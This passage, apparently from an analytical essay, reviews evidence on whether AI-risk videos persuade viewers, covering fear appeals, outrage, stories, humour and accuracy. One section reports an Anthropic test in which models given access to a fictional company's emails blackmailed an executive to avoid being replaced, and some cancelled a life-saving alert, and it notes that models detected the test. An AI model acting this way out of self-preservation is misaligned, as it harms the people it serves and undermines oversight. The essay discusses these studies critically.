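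It's unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller outside the experiment. Most people on TikTok aren't preparing for a quiz, so they would probably watch less. But people usually follow creators they like, and Chmel and colleagues think their own estimates may be too low for that reason. They also mention that a month-long experiment with college students found no change in attitudes. That was an early version of the work by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*

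### Whether effects last and add up

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested how long the effects of partisan news last. In one experiment, 3,367 people watched an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up large technology companies, a Fox News clip against it, or a cooking video. They then chose which of nine companies the government should break up. Compared with people who saw the cooking video, MSNBC viewers chose 0.49 more companies on average and Fox viewers chose 0.31 fewer. A week later, the differences had shrunk to 0.23 for MSNBC and 0.11 for Fox, and the Fox difference could easily be due to chance.

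About half of the MSNBC clip's effect therefore survived for a week, at least among the 54% of participants who came back. In a similar experiment with articles, the effect of the MSNBC articles didn't fade at all, but that of the Fox articles almost disappeared. In an earlier experiment, one Fox article opposing marijuana legalisation still had a measurable effect about two weeks later, though participants had been able to choose another article in the meantime. Chloe Wittenberg's 2023 thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, also found that both video and text still had an effect several days later. So a short video's effect on opinions can outlast the survey, but these studies don't show whether it lasts for months.

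The MSNBC result also shows how an average can mislead. Right after watching, 76% of people who saw the MSNBC clip wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77% of those who saw the sandwich video. The clip seems to have made people who already favoured break-ups name more companies, without increasing the number who favoured them. A video about extinction could likewise raise average concern by making worried people more worried.

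Trazzi's "progressive exposure" and Rob Wiblin's advice to post repeatedly both rely on the effects of repeated exposure adding up. Baum and colleagues tried to test this by showing some people partisan articles on marijuana in two successive weeks. They found no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one, but the test was too weak to rule this out. The 1,194 people in this part of the experiment were spread over nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 in each. For Fox articles, the effect of a second article could have been anything from strongly negative to several times the effect of the first.

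Much larger samples would help, but the number of participants needed soon becomes unrealistic. Researchers can show that one article works by comparing its readers with people who read something unrelated. They have to compare people who read two articles with people who read one to show that the second adds something, and that difference is likely to be smaller. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Baum and colleagues concluded that an adequate experiment would be virtually impossible.

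Small effects may still add up. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one advertisement is a tiny fraction of the political messages a person sees in a lifetime, so media could shape people's opinions even if each message does very little. Experiments are poorly suited to detecting such a cumulative effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed ten years of relevant experiments in the journal PNAS and found a median exposure of only 101 seconds.

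But repetition doesn't always help. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. People who trusted scientific authority became more supportive of action, while those who didn't found the messages increasingly tiring and became less supportive. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, months of videos shifted opinions by about 0.1 standard deviations, no more than the immediate effect of a single clip in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The two studies measured different opinions, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that persuasion grows in proportion to the number of videos watched.

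The table compares these studies with the ideal design. Only the last two included a follow-up, and neither was about AI risk.

| Study | Subject | Random assignment | Control group | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI and extinction | No | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | AI and extinction | No | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI risks (headlines) | Yes | Yes | No |
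| Wittenberg and colleagues | Political issues, COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baum and colleagues | Marijuana, technology companies | Yes | Yes | One to two weeks |
| Chmel and colleagues | Progressive politics | Yes | Yes | Surveys in October and January |

### Multiplying reach by effect

Even a tiny effect on each viewer can matter if enough people watch. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it and how much it affects each of them, but that the number of people varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one.

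The figures for AI content fit this pattern. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored got over 200 times as many views as all the recent videos on ControlAI's own channel combined. In the Observatory's second round, by contrast, the largest increase in extinction estimates from any item was less than three times the smallest.

Suppose 10 million people watch a video and 1% change their minds, while 100 people go to a talk and 20% change theirs. The talk is 20 times as persuasive per person, but the video changes 100,000 minds and the talk changes 20. The talk would change more minds only if the video persuaded fewer than one viewer in 500,000.

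These totals are too high if many people already agreed or if the changes don't last. Suppose 70% of the viewers and 90% of the listeners already agreed, so the 1% and 20% apply only to the rest. Suppose also that within a month 90% of the people persuaded by the video change back, but only half of those persuaded by the talk do.

| | Video | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| People who change their minds, if nobody agreed beforehand | 100,000 | 20 |
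| People who change their minds, allowing for those who already agreed | 30,000 | 2 |
| People whose minds are still changed after a month | 3,000 | 1 |

The video still produces far more lasting changes than the talk, but it also costs more. If it cost $160,000, about what 80,000 Hours spent on its first video, each lasting change would cost around $53. If the talk cost $1,000, its one lasting change would cost about 19 times as much.

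That is a large gap, but supporters of depth could reasonably say that some changes of mind matter much more than others. If the person persuaded by the talk became an AI safety researcher, as some of Robert Miles's viewers did, that might well matter more than 19 people becoming somewhat more worried. The calculation favours reach only if the campaign aims to change many opinions.

The case for reaching a large audience also assumes that the video works. If the true effect is zero, 10 million viewers add nothing. If the video persuades 1% of them and puts off another 1%, it changes 200,000 minds but leaves the overall balance of opinion where it was. A larger audience also multiplies any harmful effect, so campaigners should want some evidence of the effect's direction before they spend heavily on reach.

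Plausible effects are so small that they are very hard to measure. Suppose a video raises the share of people who agree with its message from 30% to 31%. A simple experiment would need about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about six percentage points or more. Asking people's views beforehand and using a more detailed scale could help them detect smaller effects. But a small experiment could still find no effect from a video that persuaded 100,000 of its 10 million viewers.

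## What fear, stories and humour do, and whether concern becomes action

People who make videos about AI risk try to frighten viewers, absorb them in a story or make them laugh, sometimes all within a minute. Few researchers have tested these methods in messages about AI, but since the 1950s many more have studied frightening messages about smoking, dangerous driving and disease.

### Fear and a way out

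A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. On the standard account, the extended parallel process model, people first judge whether the threat is serious and could happen to them. If not, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they ask whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to avoid the danger, for example by getting a vaccine, while those who think they can't will try to get rid of the fear. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls these responses danger control and fear control.

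Fear control can take several forms. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach in 1953 described people who stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or forgot the message and played down the threat. Someone who watches a video about extinction and comments that the presenter is a crank may have weighed the argument and rejected it, or may just be trying to feel less afraid.

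Efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a threat, has two parts. Self-efficacy is confidence that you can take the recommended step, and response efficacy is confidence that the step would work. A person can have one without the other. For example, almost anyone can email a senator, but many people doubt that it would make any difference.

The evidence doesn't support the strong version of the theory that fear without efficacy leads to avoidance. That version predicts that a video will do more harm than good if it convinces people they are doomed and offers no way out. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction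 by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. So leaving out the solution seems to waste about half of the effect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found that:

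- High levels of fear worked no better than moderate ones. The difference was −0.05, though only 21 samples allowed this comparison and the true figure could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.
- Messages had about twice as much effect when they recommended doing something once (0.43) as when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). This should favour signing a petition over years of activism.
- Messages that only stressed how severe a threat was changed attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own vulnerability affected all three.

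These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result because most of them are between different experiments. Messages with an efficacy statement may also have been about easier problems.

Seven years later, a narrower analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy and covered only what people did or intended to do, not their attitudes. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, the average effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 for messages that said the recommended action would work and 0.18 for messages without that information. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it). The two analyses share many studies, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

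AI campaigners can make it very easy to contact a legislator, but that mainly increases self-efficacy. Convincing people that contacting a legislator would help seems to matter more, and is harder to do honestly. Rob Wiblin's argument that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence is the right kind of information for this, and a clip that says only that everyone will die leaves it out.

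Not everyone accepts that fear works this reliably. University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 2015 analysis with one from 2013, in which threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. The 2013 analysis covered only six studies, but they tested the theory more directly. Practitioners also disagree, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both large analyses, told PsyPost that fear is no panacea because its effect is still small.

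The effect may be smaller still for AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health, where people can usually protect themselves by changing their own behaviour, but nobody can protect themselves from superintelligence that way. The category closest to AI, messages about the environment, had an effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated a larger effect, 0.24, for environmental and social topics, perhaps partly because they also counted attitudes, but the true figure could be as low as 0.02.

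Calls for new laws may provoke less resistance than calls for people to change their habits. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) reports an experiment in which people felt more pressured and resisted more when a climate message called on individuals to act than when it called for policy. Most AI risk videos already call for policy.

### A test with 1,200 Americans

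The most relevant experiment on emotion and AI risk comes from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or no article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals misused it or it escaped control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading and answered questions about the risk and what to do about it.

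| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How high people rated the risk | Fear, then mixed, then hope | Fear raised it, but the fear article was less credible, which held it back |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hope, though the three articles did not differ significantly | Belief that regulation would work, credibility and fear |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear | Fear increased support and hope reduced it |
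| Intention to read or talk more about the risk | Fear and hope | Strong emotion of either kind |

Among people who read the fear article, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share giving the lowest rating was two-thirds smaller than in the control group. These are large differences for one article, but more than nine in ten of its readers still gave a rating below 7.

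The result on regulation fits the theory well. Fear increased support, but Roniger concluded that conveying how effective regulation could be seemed even more important. This probably explains why the hope article did at least as well as the fear article while frightening people less. In an automated summary on the forum where Roniger posted the results, hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". That overstates the finding, since the difference between the articles could easily be due to chance.

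People who feel hopeful have less reason to want a pause, so creators who want a pause may need different videos from those who want a regulator. Too much reassurance could be counterproductive for groups like ControlAI and MIRI.

The main weakness, which Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, is that the study used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could have caused the results. The explanations in the table are also less certain than the effects, because Roniger randomised the articles but not people's feelings about them. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely both to report fear and to want a pause. Roniger acknowledged other problems, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and later said it was hard to base solid recommendations on this study alone. The study also used text, and measured only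 what people said immediately after reading.

### Why moral outrage spreads

Fear can change the people who see a message, and emotion also affects how many people see it. The best-known evidence is about moral-emotional words, which express both a feeling and a judgement of right and wrong. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted these words in Twitter posts about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word was associated with about 20% more retweets.

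*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises one explanation of why moral outrage spreads. People share it partly to show which group they belong to, such posts catch attention well, and platforms then amplify whatever gets a response. By this account, "AI companies are gambling with your children's lives" should spread more easily than "we don't know how to specify an AI system's goals".

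Burton, Cruz and Hahn seriously challenged the finding in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021). They reproduced the original result from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Before they adjusted for factors such as follower numbers, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, and did better than moral-emotional words on their own in five.

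Burton and colleagues used the correlation between the letter Z and retweets to show how easily a huge, messy dataset produces meaningless correlations. Researchers can also choose what to adjust for and whether to exclude the few posts that get most of the retweets, and these choices can reverse the result.

Some of the original team responded with a much larger study, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They fixed their methods in advance, analysed 849,266 new messages and found a 15% increase in shares per moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five labs, with 4.8 million messages, and estimated the increase at 12%, with a likely range of 6% to 19%. At 12% a word, a post with five more moral-emotional words would get about 76% more shares (1.12⁵ ≈ 1.76).

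So the pattern is probably real, though weaker than the first study suggested. But a larger sample can't show that the words cause the sharing. Experiments are better for this, and those in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) suggest that such words make people more likely to say they would share a message. In the experiments, people who shared such messages about politics seemed more loyal to their own side, but also less open-minded, and less worth talking to for people on the other side. AI campaigners currently have support from both parties, so they have more to lose from this than most.

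Outrage isn't always the best way to spread a message. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word in a tweet about COVID-19 research was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear association. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Twitter, where posts spread mainly through sharing. TikTok's feed depends heavily on whether people finish a video, and people may not finish the furious videos they share.

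### Stories

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. People who are following a character and wondering what happens next have less attention left for arguing with the message. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this idea in experiments published in 2000, using stories that included one about a girl murdered in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story and the less of it struck them as false. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

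That helps explain why *AI 2027* works so well on video and why it makes some people uneasy. A viewer caught up in the plot may accept a doubtful claim about how fast AI will improve, even if the presenter clearly says the story is speculative.

Absorption may matter less than making a danger feel personal. In the two writing experiments described earlier, Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured how absorbed people were. Feeling closer to the problem accounted for most of the attitude change their analysis could explain, while absorption by itself accounted for almost none. They didn't randomise either factor, so this is only suggestive.

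*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics. Every story increased concern, but the versions with a victim increased it more, apparently because people found them more vivid.

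This approach can evidently work with an invented victim. The most compelling story in the experiment was about someone killed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed, and it was the only story that hadn't come from a news report. So creators could use the approach even for extinction, which seems a bad subject for it because extinction has no victims yet and would eventually have billions. They could follow one family through a catastrophe rather than announce that eight billion people will die.

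One commenter objected that concern is a good goal only if people also understand something true. The post accepts that vividness can go too far, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so with nuclear power.

A story can increase empathy without changing what people support. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), American parents read either a factual report on climate change or AI-written letters describing life in 2050. Some letters came from a stranger, and others came from the parent's own future child and used the child's name and details. Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child did no better than letters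 from a stranger.

The letters also made a good outcome seem less likely, which is close to the risk described in the theory of fear appeals. However, of the 2,422 parents who passed the other checks, the main analysis included only the 1,654 who read both of the futures they were given. More of these parents were in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The factual report may itself have been persuasive, leaving the letters little to add.

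### Jokes and memes

Humour can draw attention to a subject that people would rather avoid. Someone who would scroll past a warning about extinction might watch a comedy sketch about it and send the sketch to a friend. Humour can also lower people's resistance to the message, but sometimes it does so by making them think that nobody is being serious.

In 2007, Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne studied how humour affects persuasion, using comedians' material on social issues. People who found the message funny liked the comedian more and argued with the message less, but they were also more likely to dismiss it as a joke that had no bearing on their opinions. The researchers suggested that the message might become more persuasive later, if people remembered the point but forgot it was a joke.

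In a more worrying 2011 experiment by Moyer-Gusé, Chad Mahood and Sarah Brookes, jokes about an unplanned pregnancy in a television comedy again made viewers argue less, but also made the consequences of unprotected sex seem less serious, and viewers became more willing to have it. A meme about a rogue AI could similarly make people more familiar with the danger and less afraid of it.

Whether a joke helps may depend on the audience. An experiment in the data collected by Tannenbaum and colleagues compared stronger and weaker threats in advertisements with and without humour. Among people with low scores on a measure called "past threat", the stronger threat worked better than the weaker one when the advertisement included jokes (0.60) and had no clear effect when it didn't (−0.28). Among people with high scores, the stronger threat worked better without jokes (0.62) and backfired with them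 (−0.58). Each group had only 48 people, which gives each figure a margin of error of nearly 0.6. The results are a reason to test jokes on different audiences, but they are too uncertain to predict which audiences will like them.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on memes about AI extinction. Shares and follower counts don't show whether these memes make people take the risk seriously, because a meme that made the danger seem silly could attract just as many. An experiment would be cheap to run, since participants would need only seconds to read a meme. Researchers could show each participant a funny meme, a serious post making the same point, or an unrelated post, then ask how likely and how serious they think the risk is.

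### What people did after three famous films

Frightening viewers doesn't necessarily make them act. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites two psychologists who argued that we can't tell from someone's fear whether they will sell shares, check the forecast or run away. Few experiments follow people long enough to see what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw a milder one.

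Films and viral videos on other subjects give a better idea of what happens outside an experiment. *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, is probably the most encouraging case. In 2010 the psychologist Jessica Nolan reported that watching it increased people's knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce their emissions. But in a second study, people hadn't necessarily acted on this willingness a month after seeing the film.

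The economist Grant Jacobsen studied whether the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments that fund emission cuts elsewhere. Buying them was voluntary and fairly unusual in 2006, when the film came out. Jacobsen compared American postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away. In the two months after its release, purchases rose by 50% in the nearer areas relative to the others. The two groups had similar buying patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the rise.

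There was little sign that the people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later, so the film seems to have prompted action that didn't become a habit. This fits research findings that fear appeals work better for one-off actions. The lack of repetition matters less if a campaign needs people to act only once, for instance to write to a legislator before a vote.

The 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change suddenly freezes much of the northern hemisphere, is closer to a story about AI takeover. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming and more willing to act on it, including politically. But most adults hadn't seen it, and it didn't noticeably shift opinion across the country. Worried people may also have been more likely to see the film, and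 Leiserowitz's statistical adjustments for differences between viewers and non-viewers can't fully correct for that.

A British team led by Thomas Lowe surveyed people who saw the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. After seeing it, viewers were more concerned about climate change but thought that extreme events like those in the film were less likely. They had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and many wanted to act but didn't know what they could do. An AI story that ends with machines killing everyone could easily have the same effect, making viewers more anxious about AI in general but more inclined to think of extinction as something from a film.

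*Kony 2012* shows that attention guarantees little. The charity Invisible Children released the half-hour video in March 2012 to make Joseph Kony, the leader of a militia that abducted children in central Africa, so famous that governments would have to catch him. It got about 100 million views in six days. The video also did much of what the research recommends by following one former victim, naming a villain and giving viewers simple things to do, such as contacting celebrities and politicians, buying a kit and putting up posters on the night of 20 April.

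Many people took the easy steps of sharing the video, writing to the people it listed and buying the kits. But on the night, few turned up in many cities, including some where thousands had said online that they would. Most of them had lost interest within six weeks, though strong criticism of the film and the director's very public breakdown probably made this worse.

The campaign had some political influence. Dozens of American senators backed a resolution condemning Kony, and the United States continued to help look for him. But President Obama had already sent about 100 military advisers in 2011, before the video came out, so it's hard to say how much the campaign changed. American and Ugandan forces gave up the search in 2017 without catching him. By then Invisible Children had cut most of its American staff.

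All three cases suggest that campaigns should have something useful ready for viewers to do within days. *Kony 2012* also shows that this isn't enough if success depends on a long effort by governments. Getting governments to restrain a rich industry indefinitely, as AI campaigners want, is even harder than getting them to find one man.

### Counting emails

AI risk videos can produce action too. The best count comes from the Siliconversations video mentioned earlier, which led to about one email for every 40 views. That's a very good response for a video, and the emails are better evidence than another million views would be, because each one took some effort.

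The video's effect is hard to determine. Some of the emails may have come from regular campaigners who would have written that month anyway. One person can send several emails or watch the video more than once, so the share of viewers who wrote could be higher or lower than 2.5%. The channel's viewers were probably much more interested in AI than the average person, so a campaign that paid to show the same video to 8 million strangers would probably get fewer than 200,000 emails.

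ControlAI's online tools make it easier for people to contact their lawmakers. Such tools are good for self-efficacy and make actions easy to count. But an easier action is weaker evidence of commitment, since someone who spends an evening writing a letter probably cares more than someone who sends a ready-made message in a minute. Congressional staff have told the Congressional Management Foundation, which studies how Congress works, that personal messages have more influence than form letters.

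Sign-ups can mean even less, since many people on Build American AI's supporter list may not have understood what they were joining. There is no reason to think AI safety groups have misled people this way, but a large number of sign-ups wouldn't rule it out.

Counts of messages also do not show whether the messages influenced the people who received them. ControlAI's staff also meet lawmakers in person. If an MP receives 30 emails from constituents, meets ControlAI and then signs its statement, the emails may have been decisive, may only have helped to secure the meeting, or may have made no difference.

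Here too, the campaign could promote a video only in some places, chosen at random, and then compare them with the rest on how many messages lawmakers received and how many lawmakers later supported the campaign. It could also ask the senders six months later whether they had done anything else. Their answers would help show whether Trippenbach and colleagues are right that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation. If most of the senders never acted again, the video's effect would have been short-lived, much like the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* on sales of carbon offsets.

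## What is lost when the argument is shortened

The full case for worrying about extinction from AI fills books, so even a 40-minute video has to leave most of it out. Viewers can still come away with an incomplete but accurate idea of the argument. A shorter version misleads them when it drops the conditions under which a claim holds, presents a guess as fact, overstates how much experts agree, or replaces an accurate word with a more exciting one.

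### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in its title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic gave 16 leading models, its own and its competitors', access to a fictional company's emails. A model could learn from the emails that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and the lowest rate Nolan reports was 79%.

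The murder comes from a more extreme scenario, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a company executive's life. The models faced both a threat of replacement and a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans, and most were willing to cancel the alert. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to deploy a current model that way. It had also deliberately limited the models' options so that they had to either fail at their goal or do harm.

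A Playing in the World Game blog post, *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), reproduces the transcript. The script's blackmail rates match Nolan's, and it describes the experiment as a sting operation in a controlled setting. But it says that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee" and never mentions that the employee was fictional. It also leaves out the restrictions on the model's choices and attributes the behaviour to self-preservation alone.

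Spartz asks in the video whether the researchers might have nudged the models and answers that the prompts were "totally neutral". Nobody told the models to blackmail or kill anyone, but leaving a model only two options is a considerable nudge. The video opens with the news story about an earlier test of Claude Opus 4 and says the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. In that test, according to Nolan, they encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its responses.

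Using the word "murder" is easier to defend than leaving out the conditions. Anthropic has used the same word for its own test. Its documentation for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes scenarios meant to get a model to "attempt a murder" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The new title fairly describes what the models did inside the scenario, but it misleads anyone who sees nothing else because it leaves out that nobody was in danger.

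Many people see only a video's title and thumbnail. At typical YouTube click-through rates of 2% to 10%, these are shown 9 to 49 times without a click for every click they get. An accurate title may therefore matter more than accuracy late in the video.

The earlier title doesn't seem to have been accurate either. The video's source list is called *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, and no AI blackmailed a researcher. If that was the title that flopped, it didn't flop because it was accurate. Spartz could have written that an AI let a man die in a safety test. That is still alarming, and it is true if readers understand what a test is. Creators could use YouTube's tool for testing titles against each other to find out how many views they lose by using an accurate one.

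The video is also out of date. It tells viewers that the models in the experiment are "the very same models that you use today". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

A clip announcing that Anthropic had solved the problem would leave out just as much. When Haiku 4.5 came out, Anthropic chose not to report its full results on these scenarios because the model's output often identified them as a test. Anthropic also found that training a model on scenarios much like the test can suppress blackmail without making the model behave well in unfamiliar situations. The company says its checks can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

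### A story with dates in it

A story can make a guess sound like a fact without containing a false sentence. A forecaster can give a range of outcomes, but a story has to follow one sequence of events. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the one before, every step seems likely, but the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Critics of AI in Context's *AI 2027* video think it has a problem of this kind. Matt Reardon's complaint, as the team summarised it, was mostly that the video doesn't make an argument. Reardon thought the team did better with its second video, about Grok. A commenter on the team's own account of the project listed three things that viewers should have heard:

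- The scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, so people who neither share nor trust those intuitions have little reason to accept its conclusions.
- Critics of the model behind the scenario's dates say that its assumptions largely determine the answer, whatever data goes in.
- Much of the forecast extends a graph by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showing how long a task AI can complete. Several writers argue that the graph can't support such predictions.

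These are mainly objections to the scenario, which 80,000 Hours didn't write. But a video about the scenario could still mention them in less than a minute.

The video's makers acknowledged that some YouTube commenters called it "too speculative" or accused it of fearmongering. But the reason 80,000 Hours gave for opening the channel with a compelling story doesn't answer the charge that this one sounded too certain, and they don't appear to have published a detailed reply. According to another critic, the scenario's team defended its model by saying that a bad model is better than none. The critic replied that a bad model can be worse, because numbers give an impression of rigour that a plain guess doesn't. For a mass audience the critic is probably right, since few viewers will open the model and see how rough it is.

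A video may also have less effect if it sounds too certain. This critic showed the video to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype. That is only an anecdote, but it fits Johanna Roniger's experiment, in which low credibility limited the effect of the frightening article.

The scenario has superintelligence arriving in late 2027, so nobody can check its main forecast yet. Wiblin (2026) says that short forecasts became widespread in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that people then pushed their dates back further than before in the second half of the year. So while the video was collecting millions of views, many people who follow AI closely were becoming less confident that its dates were realistic. The video's makers can't easily revise it when forecasts change, but they can update its description.

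The scenario's critics haven't been reliably right either. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously doubted that AI agents could go from stumbling prototypes to great products within six months. He accused the forecasters of ignoring the field's long history of broken promises, such as driverless cars for everyone by 2017. Agents did take longer than six months, but as of December 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The scenario's general picture of rapid progress has held up fairly well, but this supports its ending much less, because an AI system can be very good at programming without having a goal of getting rid of people.

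### Half of AI researchers

The same commenter complained that the *AI 2027* video suggests most AI experts agree with its scenario. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, 76% of experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to human-level AI. Some of them have probably changed their minds since, given how quickly AI has improved, but they didn't agree with the scenario when the video came out.

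*The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 recorded talk by the Center for Humane Technology, says three times that half of more than 700 top academics and researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* checked this claim against data from the survey, which the AI Impacts project ran among attendees of two machine learning conferences.

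Only 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted, and most of them did not answer a question about extinction. One question asked for the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Of the 162 people who answered it, 81 gave 10% or higher. Another 149 people answered a similar question that didn't mention control.

Techdirt calls the talk's claim false, and it is false as a statement about 700 people. But the figure itself is better than this suggests, since 81 of the 162 people who answered is exactly half. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which would be good enough for a talk if the people who answered were typical. The low response rate is a bigger problem than the sample size. Nobody knows what the 83% who didn't respond would have said, and people who worry about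 extinction may be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI.

The talk's critics could have said more about the survey's wording. The survey's question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive but no longer control anything. Tristan Harris, one of the speakers, promoted the talk with a picture of a crashed aeroplane and the claim that half of the researchers saw a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES". This claim left out disempowerment. A listener could also easily forget that the other half had put the chance below 10%.

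A much larger AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 had a similar result. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The talk's "half" was therefore at the top of the range found in the later survey. An accurate version would have been almost as striking, so the inaccuracy is hard to excuse.

Techdirt is a hostile source. The article's author, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, has also mapped the movement's donors. She compares the survey's organisers to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety, but her counts don't depend on that comparison.

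Reassuring claims about expert opinion can be just as loose. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites no survey for its statement that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger.

### Words that make AI sound human

Many critics object to describing AI as if it were a person that thinks, wants or decides. They say such language makes people overestimate what the systems can do and fear the wrong things. *The AI Dilemma* went further and coined the name "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature that comes to life in Jewish folklore.

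Researchers at New York University and Boston University tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned Americans to read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Each topic had two versions. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. A fifth group read three openly alarming articles. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 815 people passed the comprehension tests.

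The table shows how much average answers changed on three of the questions, each on a five-point scale. The first two columns of results combine the articles about language models with those about recommendation systems.

| Question | Human-like wording | Plain wording | Alarming articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |
| Testing can make AI safe | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
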